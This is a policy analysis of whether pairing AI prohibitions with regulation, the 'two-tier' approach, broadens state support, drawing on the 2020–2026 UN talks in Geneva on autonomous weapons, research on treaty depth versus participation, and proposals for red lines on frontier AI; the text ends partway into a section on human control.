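# Whether Pairing AI Prohibitions with Regulation Widens State Support

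## What a two-tier agreement is and how to measure support for it

A two-tier agreement is an international instrument that prohibits some systems or uses outright and regulates others in the same field, permitting them on conditions such as testing, licensing, inspection or human control. The usual alternative is a full ban, which prohibits the whole class. The two-tier structure is common in arms control, according to *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blanchard and Goussac, 2025), a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute report that draws on interviews with officials from every UN regional group.

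The two-tier approach, which pairs prohibitions with rules for what stays legal, has become prominent through the UN talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons, which identify, select and engage targets without a human operator intervening. It attracted some states there that had rejected a full ban. Governments and campaigners who want international limits on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, face a related choice. They can ask for a short list of prohibitions alone or for both tiers. Adding the second tier might bring in governments that would refuse the prohibitions alone, but it might also drive some away or give negotiators an excuse to weaken the prohibitions.

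One example is the treaty on autonomous weapons that the UN secretary-general wants states to conclude by 2026. It would prohibit weapons that function without human control or oversight and cannot be used in compliance with international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict), and it would regulate all other autonomous weapons. The European Union's AI Act is a civilian example. It bans practices such as public social scoring and allows high-risk systems onto the market if their providers meet set requirements.

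### The Geneva forum and its consensus rule

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 framework treaty with 128 states parties. Its protocols apply two general rules of humanitarian law, against indiscriminate attacks and against weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, to particular weapons. The five protocols cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosive remnants of war. Since 2017, a Group of Governmental Experts open to all the parties has discussed whether autonomous weapons need separate rules.

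Both the parties and the expert group decide by consensus, which means that a proposal passes if no state expressly objects. One government can therefore block a negotiating mandate or treaty text that the other 127 want. The UN General Assembly adopts resolutions by majority vote. Some officials told Blanchard and Goussac that a consensus outcome carries more legitimacy, while others blamed the consensus rule for deadlock. The rule also makes support hard to measure because silence counts as assent, so adoption shows only that no state disliked a text enough to block it.

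### Red lines, licensing and safety obligations

An AI red line is a proposed international prohibition of a specified AI use, capability or behaviour. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD's AI policy blog, distinguishes uses from behaviours. A red line on use restricts what people may do with AI, such as deploying it for mass surveillance of public spaces, even if the software is capable of it. A red line on behaviour restricts how a system is designed, so that it refuses, for example, to help with a biological weapon whatever its user types. Licensing means that a developer needs an authority's permission before training or deploying a model. Safety obligations are duties such as testing, reporting, auditing and security. They don't require prior permission, so a developer subject only to them can release a model without waiting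 for approval and be held accountable afterwards.

With AI, prohibition and regulation overlap more than they do with weapons. In *AI red lines*, Stuart Russell and other members of a World Economic Forum expert council expect penalties after the event for forbidden uses. For forbidden behaviours, they also envisage checks before deployment, through registration, licensing, or certification based on a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment). A behavioural red line enforced this way already includes much of a licensing scheme. The OECD post goes further and calls for developers to prove in advance that their systems will not cross the line, while conceding that they probably cannot do so for many current language models. Read literally, a one-line prohibition of self-replication could therefore keep much of today's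 frontier AI off the market, which would be close to a full ban despite the narrow wording.

### Two routes to the same text

Negotiators can reach a two-tier agreement by narrowing a broad ban or by adding rules to a narrow one, and the route determines who gives up what. If they start with a full ban, limit it to the worst cases and regulate the rest, reluctant states give up less than the opening proposal would have required. If they start with a narrow ban and add rules for systems it doesn't cover, those states give up more than the original ban required. The autonomous weapons debate took the narrowing route, starting in 2012 when civil society groups called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. AI red lines are short lists by design, so pairing them with licensing would usually mean adding rules to a narrow ban.

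An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose there are 100 states. Fifty are campaigners with no stake in the technology, thirty are buyers who plan to acquire it, and twenty are builders who make it. Every state gains 5 points from the restraint an agreement imposes on others, and joins if it would lose less than 5 points from the restraint on itself.

| Group | Number of states | Cost of a full ban | Cost of a narrow ban alone | Cost of a narrow ban plus regulation |
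|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigners | 50 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Buyers | 30 | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| Builders | 20 | 15 | 4 | 8 |
| **States that join** | | **50** | **100** | **80** |

The two-tier text in the last column is the same whether negotiators start from a full ban or a narrow one. Thirty more states support it than support a full ban, but the twenty builder states that would support a narrow ban alone do not support it.

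The loss on the adding route can be avoided. If the regulated tier brings the builders something worth 4 points, their total benefit rises to 9 points, more than the 8 they lose by joining, and all 100 states join. The benefit might be market access, if members agree to admit each other's certified products. It might also be reassurance, if inspections show that rivals bear the same burden. But reassurance is only worth something to one builder if the other builders join too, so a few early refusals can remove this benefit for the rest. Technical help with testing and oversight would probably matter more to buyers than to builders.

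The assumption that every state values every agreement equally is too simple. Some governments and campaigners regard a weak agreement as worse than none, because states with modest ambitions could point to it and declare the job done. Suppose the fifty campaigner states see the narrow ban this way and stay out, leaving it with fifty members, all buyers and builders. Adding regulation brings the campaigners in and drives the builders out, and membership rises from 50 to 80. Judged by membership alone, this would look like a success, even though every state that makes the technology had left.

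### Four levels of support

"Support" can mean very different commitments. The weakest is a vote for a General Assembly resolution, which does not bind a state to a treaty and may request very little. The first resolution on autonomous weapons, in 2023, requested that the secretary-general collect states' views. Endorsing a two-tier structure commits a government a little more. The government still need not say which systems belong in which tier, so two governments can endorse the same structure with incompatible lists in mind.

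Accepting a text is harder, because the list is now written down. A state may accept a draft as a basis for further talks without accepting it as final wording. The strongest form of support is to be legally bound, which normally takes both a signature and ratification. Signature closes the bargaining, and ratification often needs a vote in parliament. States can still leave afterwards. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, for example, cited security concerns when they announced their withdrawal from the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines.

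Any comparison of a full ban with a two-tier agreement has to measure the same level of support for both. If 120 states voted for a resolution that mentions two tiers and 30 said they would sign a full ban, we would learn almost nothing from the gap about which treaty more states would ratify. Which states support an agreement also matters. Many of the officials whom Blanchard and Goussac interviewed wanted backing from the states most likely to develop autonomous weapons, and China, India, Russia and the United States were mentioned by name. They would count passive backing, such as abstaining or not breaking consensus. Others objected to giving a handful of military powers so much influence over the law of war.

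### Three forms of dilution

Dilution is the loss of content in a prohibition during negotiation. It takes three forms, which an invented clause can illustrate: "No state shall use autonomous weapons against people."

Negotiators can narrow the scope of a ban by inserting "fully" before "autonomous", which excludes weapons with a nominal human supervisor. They can add exceptions, for instance for the defence of military bases. They can also add "in violation of international humanitarian law" to the end of the clause, so that it still sounds strict but forbids only what was already illegal.

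Negotiators can narrow a prohibition until no state has to give anything up. One interviewee told Blanchard and Goussac that a ban on "non-existent" autonomous weapons would be unacceptable, while others thought any output would give later negotiators something to build on. A prohibition that only restates existing law is harder to judge. It has some value where governments disagree about how old rules apply to a new technology, because an agreed reading removes an excuse. But a two-tier document can either describe existing law or create new law, so a state can endorse the structure, and even the text, without taking on any new obligation.

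A two-tier agreement made by narrowing a full ban prohibits less from the start. The important questions are whether the regulated tier covers the systems dropped from the prohibition, and whether the prohibition keeps shrinking once the reluctant states join the negotiations.

### Do deeper treaties attract fewer members?

Scholars of international relations have argued for decades over whether a treaty must be shallow to be popular. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) defines a treaty's depth as how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it, and much of the argument uses this definition. Other researchers had noticed that states mostly keep their treaties with little enforcement, and had concluded that enforcement hardly matters. Downs and colleagues replied that little enforcement is enough because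 states pick treaties they can easily keep.

They illustrated the point with a model of two countries that each start with tariffs of 100 per cent. The threat of two rounds of retaliation is enough to sustain a 5 per cent cut, but even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent. Their historical evidence came from arms control, trade and the environment. For example, the SALT II agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union cut missile launchers and bombers but allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent. The model and the historical cases, which they chose themselves, support a claim about enforcement. On membership, they only raised the possibility that states must choose between a demanding regime and a large one, and wrote "We do not know" in answer.

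*Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1998) argues that a group can soften the trade-off and reach deeper cooperation by adding members in sequence. It draws on the history of the European Union and twenty environmental agreements. For example, if eleven states, ranked from most to least keen on cutting pollution, all vote on a single shared limit, the sixth state's preferred limit wins. If only the five keenest vote, the third state's preferred limit wins, and it is stricter.

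*Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (Gilligan 2004) points out that this result depends on every state having the same limit. In Gilligan's model each state can accept a different limit, and a broader treaty can also be deeper. In one example, four states would each emit 1 unit of pollution without a treaty and a fifth would emit 2, for a total of 6. A treaty among the four lowers the total to 3.465. Admitting the fifth state with a lenient limit of 1.34 lowers it to 2.182, and three of the original four accept stricter limits than before because they now get something from the fifth.

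A large limitation of the model, which Gilligan acknowledges, is its assumption that no treaty takes effect until every invited state accepts it. In the example, the fifth state would do better by staying out while the others cut, but this assumption removes that option. His historical cases are illustrations, and at least one is open to dispute. He cited the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) as a body whose founders never worried that broader membership would reduce its depth. Bearce and Eldredge's *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?* later used trade data to test the GATT and its successor, the World Trade Organization, and found that each did less to promote trade between members as membership grew.

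Gilligan's distinction still fits the two tiers fairly well. A prohibition sets the same limit, zero, for every state, so the trade-off should be strongest in the prohibited tier. A regulated tier can give states different duties or deadlines, so it may be possible to admit a reluctant state without loosening the terms for the rest. However, rivals might not accept unequal duties in a matter of security.

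The statistical evidence comes mostly from environmental treaties. In *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?*, Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013) examined more than 200 of these treaties and treated depth as several separate features. Specific obligations reduced participation, while monitoring and enforcement provisions did not, and assistance to members and procedures for settling disputes increased it. They concluded that governments do not necessarily have to weaken a treaty to get more countries to join.

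Some of these findings are less certain than others. Bernauer's earlier working paper, *On Commitment Levels and Compliance Mechanisms*, found that specific obligations had a small and statistically insignificant effect. Two of the co-authors, Spilker and Koubi (2016), later studied 162 countries and 220 environmental treaties and found that "hard" treaties, with strong obligations and provisions for monitoring, enforcement and dispute settlement, do deter ratification. The two studies agree that treaties offering assistance attract more members. This is the best support in this literature for the idea that adding a regulated tier can attract enough states to offset any it deters, although help with pollution control is very different from help with frontier AI. If specific obligations do reduce participation, that is a greater problem for red lines, because a clear prohibition is a highly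 specific obligation and the World Economic Forum article lists clarity first among the properties of an enforceable red line.

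## Which states the two-tier approach won over in Geneva

### From a full ban to two tiers

In August 2020 Human Rights Watch published *Stopping Killer Robots*, a survey of the 97 countries that had stated a view on fully autonomous weapons since 2013. Thirty had called for a ban, including fifteen Latin American and eight African countries but no NATO members. China, one of the thirty, wanted to ban the use of these weapons but not their development. Russia, Israel and the United States opposed a ban outright.

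Stop Killer Robots, a coalition, had campaigned for a ban since 2013, but in November 2019 it published an outline for a treaty that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and require states to keep meaningful human control over the rest. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes humanitarian law and helps states develop it, gave the two-tier approach its best-known form in May 2021. It recommended prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. For all others, it recommended limits on the type of target, on the duration, area and scale of an attack, and on use near civilians. It also recommended enough human supervision for someone to step in and switch the weapon off.

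France and Germany had resisted a ban but proposed a similar structure in a 2021 outline to the CCW. States would renounce lethal weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and would set rules for weapons with partial autonomy. Finland, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden joined them in a 2022 paper with the same two parts.

The Red Cross and the Europeans agreed on the two-tier structure but would prohibit very different things. The Red Cross's rule against targeting people would prohibit weapons that armies are likely to want, such as a drone that finds and attacks soldiers on its own. The European prohibition would cover weapons that nobody in the chain of command controls. Few commanders would want such a weapon, so they would give up little by accepting the prohibition.

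China's prohibition would require states to give up even less. In 2022 China divided autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable systems and listed five features of the unacceptable ones: they are lethal, operate without human intervention throughout the mission, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn and change in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all five features to be unacceptable, as the wording suggests, any weapon that somebody can switch off is acceptable, even if it has the other four.

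Even some firm opponents of new law adopted the two-tier structure. In 2023 the United States, Australia, Canada, Japan, Poland, South Korea and the United Kingdom proposed draft articles that divided rules on autonomous weapons into prohibitions and other regulatory measures. The seven states based both on existing humanitarian law, so the proposal added no limits they did not already accept.

### The governments that changed position

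Four governments show how the change happened.

| State | Earlier position | First support for two tiers |
|---|---|---|
| France | 2016: called a preventive ban premature | 2021: outline with Germany |
| Germany | 2017: proposed a non-binding political declaration with France | 2021: outline with France |
| Netherlands | 2017: declined to support a moratorium | 2022: paper with six other European states |
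| United Kingdom | 2015: saw no need for a ban because existing law was sufficient | 2023: draft articles with the United States and five others, based on existing law |

The United Kingdom moved least, since its 2023 position still rests on existing law. France and Germany moved further, signing a working paper in November 2025 on the "rolling text" (United Nations, 2025). The Dutch chair of the expert group had circulated this text, in successive drafts of elements for an instrument, since 2024. The signatories wrote that the draft followed the two-tier approach and was a sufficient basis for negotiations, which they were ready to begin.

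The paper lists 44 states, made up of 42 parties to the CCW and two observers, Kiribati and Thailand. A comparison with Human Rights Watch's 2020 survey shows roughly which states had moved. Thirteen of the 44 had called for a ban, including Austria, Brazil, Mexico and Pakistan. The other 31 had not, and 19 of those are European, including France, Germany, Italy, Spain and Sweden, which all have large arms industries. Some of the 31 had never taken a clear position on a ban, so not all of them were reversing one. But the group is very different from the one that wanted a ban in 2020, and Stop Killer Robots' *Will states take the next step in 2026?* (2025) notes that it includes states with a declared military interest in autonomous weapons.

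The two-tier approach only partly won over these European governments. They helped write it, and the prohibited tier they proposed in 2021 and 2022 was one they could already accept. They did give up their preference for a political declaration or for no new instrument. The thirteen former ban supporters gave up more, at least for the time being, because the rolling text did not prohibit weapons that target people.

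### Votes and readiness to negotiate

Support in the General Assembly was high from the start. The First Committee, which deals with disarmament, has voted on an autonomous weapons resolution every year since 2023.

| Year | For | Against | Abstaining | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | The secretary-general should collect states' views |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | States should hold informal consultations in 2025 |
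| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | The CCW should complete its set of elements, with a view to future negotiation |
| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | The CCW should advance to negotiations on an instrument |

The rise from 156 to 163 between 2025 and 2026 means very little, because swings of this size can come from which states are present for the vote. The full Assembly votes again on each resolution a few weeks after the committee, and the 2023 text got 164 votes in committee but only 152 in the Assembly. In 2024 the count rose from 161 in committee to 166 in the Assembly because five states, including Botswana and Grenada, added their votes, according to *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA* (Podar, 2024).

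About as many governments voted for negotiations in 2026 as had voted for a survey of opinions in 2023, although the word "instrument" in the 2026 resolution left room for a non-binding agreement. The United States supported the 2023 resolution but joined Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea in opposing the 2026 one, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). India made a smaller move in the other direction, voting no in 2023 but not appearing among the five opponents in 2026. China, Iran and Saudi Arabia abstained in 2026.

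These votes are a poor measure of support for the two-tier approach. A state could vote for the 2025 resolution while disagreeing with the approach, because the resolution only noted that the secretary-general had called for a treaty along those lines, as Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) explains.

About 130 states have gone further and supported a legally binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026). Comparing this figure with the 30 states that wanted a ban in 2020 would exaggerate the effect of the two-tier approach, because many of the 130 did not need persuading. The Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of about 120 mostly developing countries, had already asked the CCW for a legally binding instrument in 2018. Bloc statements also hide disagreement, since India and Singapore belong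 to the movement but have been cautious about a treaty in Geneva. Fewer states were willing to speak up at the decisive moment, with Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counting 98 midway through the November 2026 conference.

The best available measure of support for the two-tier approach is the number of states ready to negotiate on the rolling text, because that text is an actual draft with two tiers. There were 42 in September 2025, when Brazil read out a joint statement. Stop Killer Robots counted 46 that November, two more than the working paper lists. *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), by the campaign's own research team, Automated Decision Research, put the total at over 70 by September 2026. Sixty-six of them were parties to the CCW, just over half of the treaty's 128 parties.

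Most of the later growth in support seems to have come from Africa. In September 2026 Brazil spoke for 47 states, only three more than had signed the working paper ten months earlier, while Algeria spoke for all the African parties. Eight African states had wanted a full ban in 2020. Their readiness to negotiate on a weaker text matters for the treaty's chances, but it does not show that the two-tier approach attracts states that dislike bans. The evidence for that comes mainly from the European governments, most of which had signed up by November 2025.

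### The consensus of 4 September 2026

On 4 September 2026 the expert group adopted its final report, with a set of elements for an instrument, by consensus. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported the Dutch foreign minister's announcement that 128 states had reached agreement. Under the consensus rule, this means only that none of them objected.

At a preparatory meeting the following week, governments explained what they thought they had agreed to. Speech-recognition software produced the United Nations' transcript of the meeting, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, which the UN does not treat as official, so its exact wording may be unreliable. Spain said the report followed the two-tier approach, which it said a growing number of delegations, and eventually all of them, had welcomed. France said the report confirmed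 the double approach of prohibitions and regulations, but Cuba said it regretted that the text did not reflect that approach.

Other speakers' statements help explain why delegations disagreed about a report they had all just adopted. The chair listed prohibitions and regulations, tied to existing humanitarian law, among the report's elements. The Red Cross credited the group with developing a structure of prohibitions and restrictions, but said the report mostly restated general rules of humanitarian law. Brazil said the clear prohibitions in earlier drafts had been weakened. Spain and France therefore seem to have been describing how the report was organized, while Cuba was asking whether the prohibited tier contained anything new. By Cuba's standard, the two-tier approach had not won everyone over, because the governments that opposed new prohibitions had not accepted any.

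The consensus on the report does not show that all 128 parties support a two-tier treaty. Russia welcomed the report and hoped the Review Conference would endorse it, but in the same speech it rejected both tiers, saying that its position was unchanged and that it saw no convincing argument for additional restrictions or prohibitions.

Agreeing to the report also committed states to little. The group's mandate was to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", meaning that the instrument might or might not be binding. The chair said the recommendation to endorse the elements was without prejudice to future discussions. Israel reminded the meeting of this and said that states should view the outcome in that light. On the four levels of support, the September report shows that governments accepted a text as a basis for more talks, but not that they would sign it.

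### Why four governments held back

Russia told the September meeting that humanitarian law already applies in full to weapons that use AI and that states should decide for themselves how to exercise human control. It added that autonomous weapons have large advantages and can reduce the harm done in war. A regulated tier does not meet these objections. If existing law is enough, new rules for permitted weapons are as unnecessary as new prohibitions. A regulated tier also takes away some of the national discretion that Russia wants to keep.

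The United States was more receptive, praising the agreed description of an autonomous weapon and the passages on human judgment and control. But it wanted more time to work out how existing rules apply, a mandate of several years with more meetings, and subgroups for legal and technical questions. It also proposed that states voluntarily exchange information about their own practice. It seems to object to binding rules and the pace of the talks more than to dividing the subject into two parts, which it had proposed itself in 2023. It might therefore accept detailed rules for the regulated tier as guidance but refuse them in a treaty.

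India said that any framework should not impede legitimate research, development and peaceful uses, and that states should avoid stigmatising new technologies. Frontier AI developers would recognise this worry. India also said that countries face different security conditions, and it opposed parallel sets of rules in other forums. A regulated tier could in principle address the point about research by stating what remains legal, but India did not ask for this. It asked for more time to deliberate and for a place where governments could compare how they apply the agreed elements at home.

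Singapore's reasoning depended on the other three. It said that many people saw a legally binding instrument as the "gold standard", but that a premature one would not meet that standard and would hardly be effective if the states with significant capabilities stayed out. Singapore was therefore waiting for those building the technology to join, and each refusal by a military power added to its reasons for holding back.

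### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW's parties met from 16 to 20 November 2026 to decide what should follow the expert group. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027, with a draft protocol the same year. They did not specify any prohibitions or restrictions and left that content to the negotiators (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). Peru's ambassador, who was to chair the committee on the subject, suggested a slower schedule with a draft protocol by 2028. The United States proposed a five-year timetable for non-binding guidelines, according to WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026).

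*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) is the most detailed published account of the bargaining. Magnus Løvold, who works for Lex International, a legal advocacy group that wants a treaty, describes how the majority traded away one commitment after another. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. By Thursday evening delegates had put the main parts of the proposal in square brackets, the UN's sign for disputed text. On Friday night "protocol" became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements".

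At about two in the morning on Saturday, the draft mandate was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three both terms had been removed, and the conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The new mandate runs for two years. The experts can recommend the instrument's legal status, and a binding protocol remains possible, as A News reported.

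Most press coverage focused on the missing promise of a treaty. The loss of "prohibitions and restrictions" was at least as serious for the two-tier approach, because those words were the mandate's only mention of the two tiers. The draft had already stopped guaranteeing a binding text when Russia refused the words, so fear of binding law alone does not explain the refusal. Russia would not let the approach be named as the aim of further talks, eleven weeks after Spain said that everyone had come to welcome it.

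Accounts differ on how far the United States shared responsibility with Russia. Løvold blames both countries in the headline. Diplomats quoted by the Guardian accused Russia of deliberate obstruction but said the American delegates had looked for wording everyone could accept, according to Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, which relayed the Guardian's report. The two accounts are compatible, because the American delegation could have wanted an agreement but preferred a weak one.

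The reports conflict more sharply on France and Germany. Antena 3 lists both among the countries that opposed a new binding law and preferred a non-binding agreement. WGCU, an American public broadcaster, lists them among at least 50 countries that wanted a strict timetable for binding rules. Their own statements fit neither version exactly. In November 2025 both said they were ready to negotiate on the rolling text, but the paper they signed refers to "an instrument" without specifying that it must be binding. In September 2026 France said the next mandate could be for negotiations, and then that it would work towards any mandate that could win consensus. Germany said it looked forward to discussing the mandate and working on a "meaningful instrument". On this evidence, both governments support two tiers and are willing to negotiate, and neither made a binding treaty a condition.

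### Other explanations for the growth in support

The two-tier structure is only one possible cause of the growth in support, and war is an obvious alternative. Deen (2026), in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, writes that the spread of autonomous weapons, particularly drones, in current conflicts triggered the call for a treaty. Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) reports that many drones in Ukraine now use AI to steer themselves over the last 500 metres of an attack. The use of these weapons could well explain why governments that already wanted rules became more impatient in 2025 and 2026. It explains the original move to two tiers less well, because the Red Cross recommendation and the Franco-German outline both date from 2021, before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

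War has also pushed some governments the other way. Russia, Israel and the United States, which have all been fighting wars, voted against the 2026 resolution. Al-Monitor (2026) listed geopolitical tensions and the recent European withdrawals from the landmine treaty over Russian threats among the difficulties surrounding the March 2026 talks. A government that feels threatened may think about buying autonomous weapons before it thinks about restricting them.

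The effect of campaigning is harder to separate from that of the two-tier structure. Some events came too late to explain the count of 70, such as the New York forum that six governments, the Red Cross and others co-sponsored in September 2026 (Future of Life Institute, *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons*, 2026). But pressure on governments had been building for more than a decade, and in October 2023 the UN secretary-general and the president of the Red Cross jointly called for new law. The strongest argument that the structure also mattered is that seven years of campaigning for a ban had not persuaded a single NATO member, whereas once a two-tier approach was proposed, several members helped draft proposals and later said they were ready to negotiate. This comparison is suggestive at best, because campaigners may also have become more effective over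 the same period.

Some governments may also have joined the September consensus on a weak report to keep the subject in the CCW, where they had a veto, whatever they thought of two tiers. The expert group's chair had warned in March, as Al-Monitor reported, that some countries might pursue a breakaway treaty if the CCW failed to agree. Russia said in September that discussion in other forums would be counterproductive, and India and South Korea also warned against fragmentation. The November mandate would suit governments with this aim too, since it keeps the work in the CCW and requires consensus at the end.

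Supporters can test their numbers without Russia's consent. Under Article 8 of the CCW, a state can propose a new protocol in writing, and if a majority of the parties agree, the UN must convene a negotiating conference open to all states. Stop Killer Robots puts the threshold at 65 parties. By August 2026, 66 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the rolling text, but most of them, including France and Germany, meant negotiations inside the CCW, with the major military powers taking part.

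## What happened to the prohibitions in the Geneva text

To reach consensus in September 2026, the expert group dropped at least two of the four bans in the prohibited tier. In the last two days of talks, it removed a ban on using weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit, and another on making or transferring weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law. It had never accepted a ban on weapons that target people. The regulated tier also lost content, which matters when judging whether the two-tier structure caused the losses.

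### Five clauses in three drafts

The expert group's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, contained four prohibitions. The first covered the use of autonomous weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, are inherently indiscriminate, or otherwise cannot comply with humanitarian law. The second covered the use of weapons whose effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as that law requires. The third barred attacks on civilians and civilian objects, and the fourth barred states from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring weapons that cannot comply with the law. The regulated tier consisted largely of measures states "should" take, such as realistic testing and limits on the duration and area of an attack. The whole text was provisional because the group worked on the understanding that no part was agreed until all of it was.

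In July 2026 the chair circulated a draft report based on the rolling text, then revised it during the final session, from 31 August to 4 September. The group did not publish the report when adopting it, according to Watson's *Uno erzielt Fortschritt bei Einschränkung von «Killer-Robotern»* (2026), so the first accounts of its contents came from delegations.

| Clause | December 2025 | July 2026 | September 2026 |
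|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on use where effects cannot be anticipated and limited | Included | Included | Dropped |
| Ban on making, acquiring or transferring unlawful weapons | Included, with exceptions | Included | Dropped |
| Restriction to military objectives by nature | Recommended, but worded as "military objects" | Dropped | Apparently not restored |
| Predictability, reliability and traceability | Absent | Included | Dropped |
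| Ban on weapons that target people | Absent | Absent | Absent |

The Red Cross assessed the July draft, which still contained all four prohibitions, in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), issued in August. It considered the draft a strong and sufficient basis for negotiations and urged states to keep all four, above all the one on effects. According to the United Nations transcript, it said at the preparatory meeting a week after the final cuts that a ban on unpredictable weapons had enjoyed broad support throughout the talks but was missing from the final text. It called the report's lack of specific guidance a missed opportunity.

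The ban on effects was probably dropped very late. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), another automatic transcript, records at length the chair's explanation, on Thursday 3 September, of the main changes in his revised draft. He did not mention this ban, which suggests that it was dropped in the remaining day and a half.

The Red Cross also wanted to bring back a restriction limiting targets to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. Other objects become lawful targets only through their use, purpose or location. The Red Cross paper gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to civilian service. An autonomous weapon sent to attack the bus could strike it after the soldiers had got off.

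The paper cites the rolling texts of May and December 2025 for this restriction, but the copy of the December text on the Italian disarmament mission's website has "military objects", a looser phrase that might include the bus. Either the drafters had already loosened the restriction by then, or they thought the two phrases meant the same thing. Either way, the restriction in the December text was only one of the measures that states "should" take, so removing it weakened the regulated tier.

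Brazil said in September that every earlier version of the rolling text had included requirements of predictability, reliability and traceability, but the December version omits them. Acheson (2026) reports in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, a newsletter from the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, that participants at a January consultation complained about their absence. The requirements had returned by the July draft, along with explainability.

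Much of the open debate about these requirements in the final session concerned wording. Australia and Singapore wanted weapons to be "adequately" or "sufficiently" predictable, according to the United Nations transcript. The United Kingdom thought "explainable" would be clearer than "traceable", an engineering term meaning that people can reconstruct how an AI system was built and how it reached an output. Ukraine said the requirements were common sense, since any responsible user would want a reliable weapon. On Thursday the chair kept the terms and added an explanation of what they required, but acknowledged that some delegations did not regard them as agreed terms in humanitarian law. The report that the group adopted the next day did not include them.

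The ban on weapons that target people was never in these drafts, so negotiators could not have traded it away at the end. The Red Cross proposed it again in August, covering any system triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile represents people. It found it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon would not create a significant risk of unlawful attacks on civilians and on wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also warned that the weapons could spread to police forces and armed groups. The ban would have added to existing law, which generally allows attacks on enemy soldiers. After the November conference, the Red Cross was still asking for this ban and for one on unpredictable weapons, A News reported.

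### What a ban on unlawful weapons adds

A ban on weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law may add nothing to that law, because any use of such a weapon would already be illegal. The ban on effects had a similar weakness because it applied only where humanitarian law already required users to anticipate and limit those effects. A 2025 United Nations draft resolution treated the general rule as existing law, with the General Assembly "reaffirming" that states must not use any weapon that cannot comply.

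Supporters answer that the old rules are too general to settle new cases. Suppose a drone searches 200 square kilometres for six hours and attacks whatever its software classifies as a military truck. Two governments that both accept the rule against indiscriminate attacks could still disagree about whether the drone's attacks break it. A clause on effects would at least narrow the question to whether the commander could foresee and limit what the drone would hit. In March 2026 the Red Cross told the group that its text should clarify how existing rules apply to autonomous weapons and add specific measures, according to Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*. Austria warned in September that many different national interpretations could undermine the law.

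The ban on making and transferring unlawful weapons would have added more to humanitarian law, which mainly governs how weapons are used. It would have applied to factories and warehouses before any weapon was used. But a large exception let states keep or acquire a minimum quantity for training and for developing countermeasures. The chair had taken the exception from the Convention on Cluster Munitions, Acheson reports, and one participant in the January consultation objected that he had left out that treaty's reporting and transparency duties.

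The chair removed the whole clause on Thursday. He explained that some delegations could not accept "shall", because it implies a treaty obligation, while "should" risked weakening obligations that states already had. Austria, Brazil and Belgium said the same day that they regretted the removal.

Türkiye's behaviour is good evidence that restating the law has some effect. According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye stated on the last evening that every "must" in the text reflected existing obligations and applied to each state only to the extent of that state's own commitments. Türkiye has not joined Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that contains many of the detailed rules on attacks. If 128 states endorse one of those rules without qualification, lawyers can later cite the endorsement as evidence that the rule has become customary law and binds non-members too. Türkiye said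 that its acceptance should not be read this way, which it would be unlikely to do if it thought the restatement had no effect.

Brazil argued that the final report did not fully restate existing law, because it failed to recognise that the law already prohibits weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate or limit. So at least one government would not accept the clause, even though critics could call it redundant. Governments may have disagreed about whether it described existing law accurately. The United States had said on Thursday that its main remaining concern was for the text to state legal principles correctly and to mark clearly anything that was not a legal principle.

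### The dispute over human control

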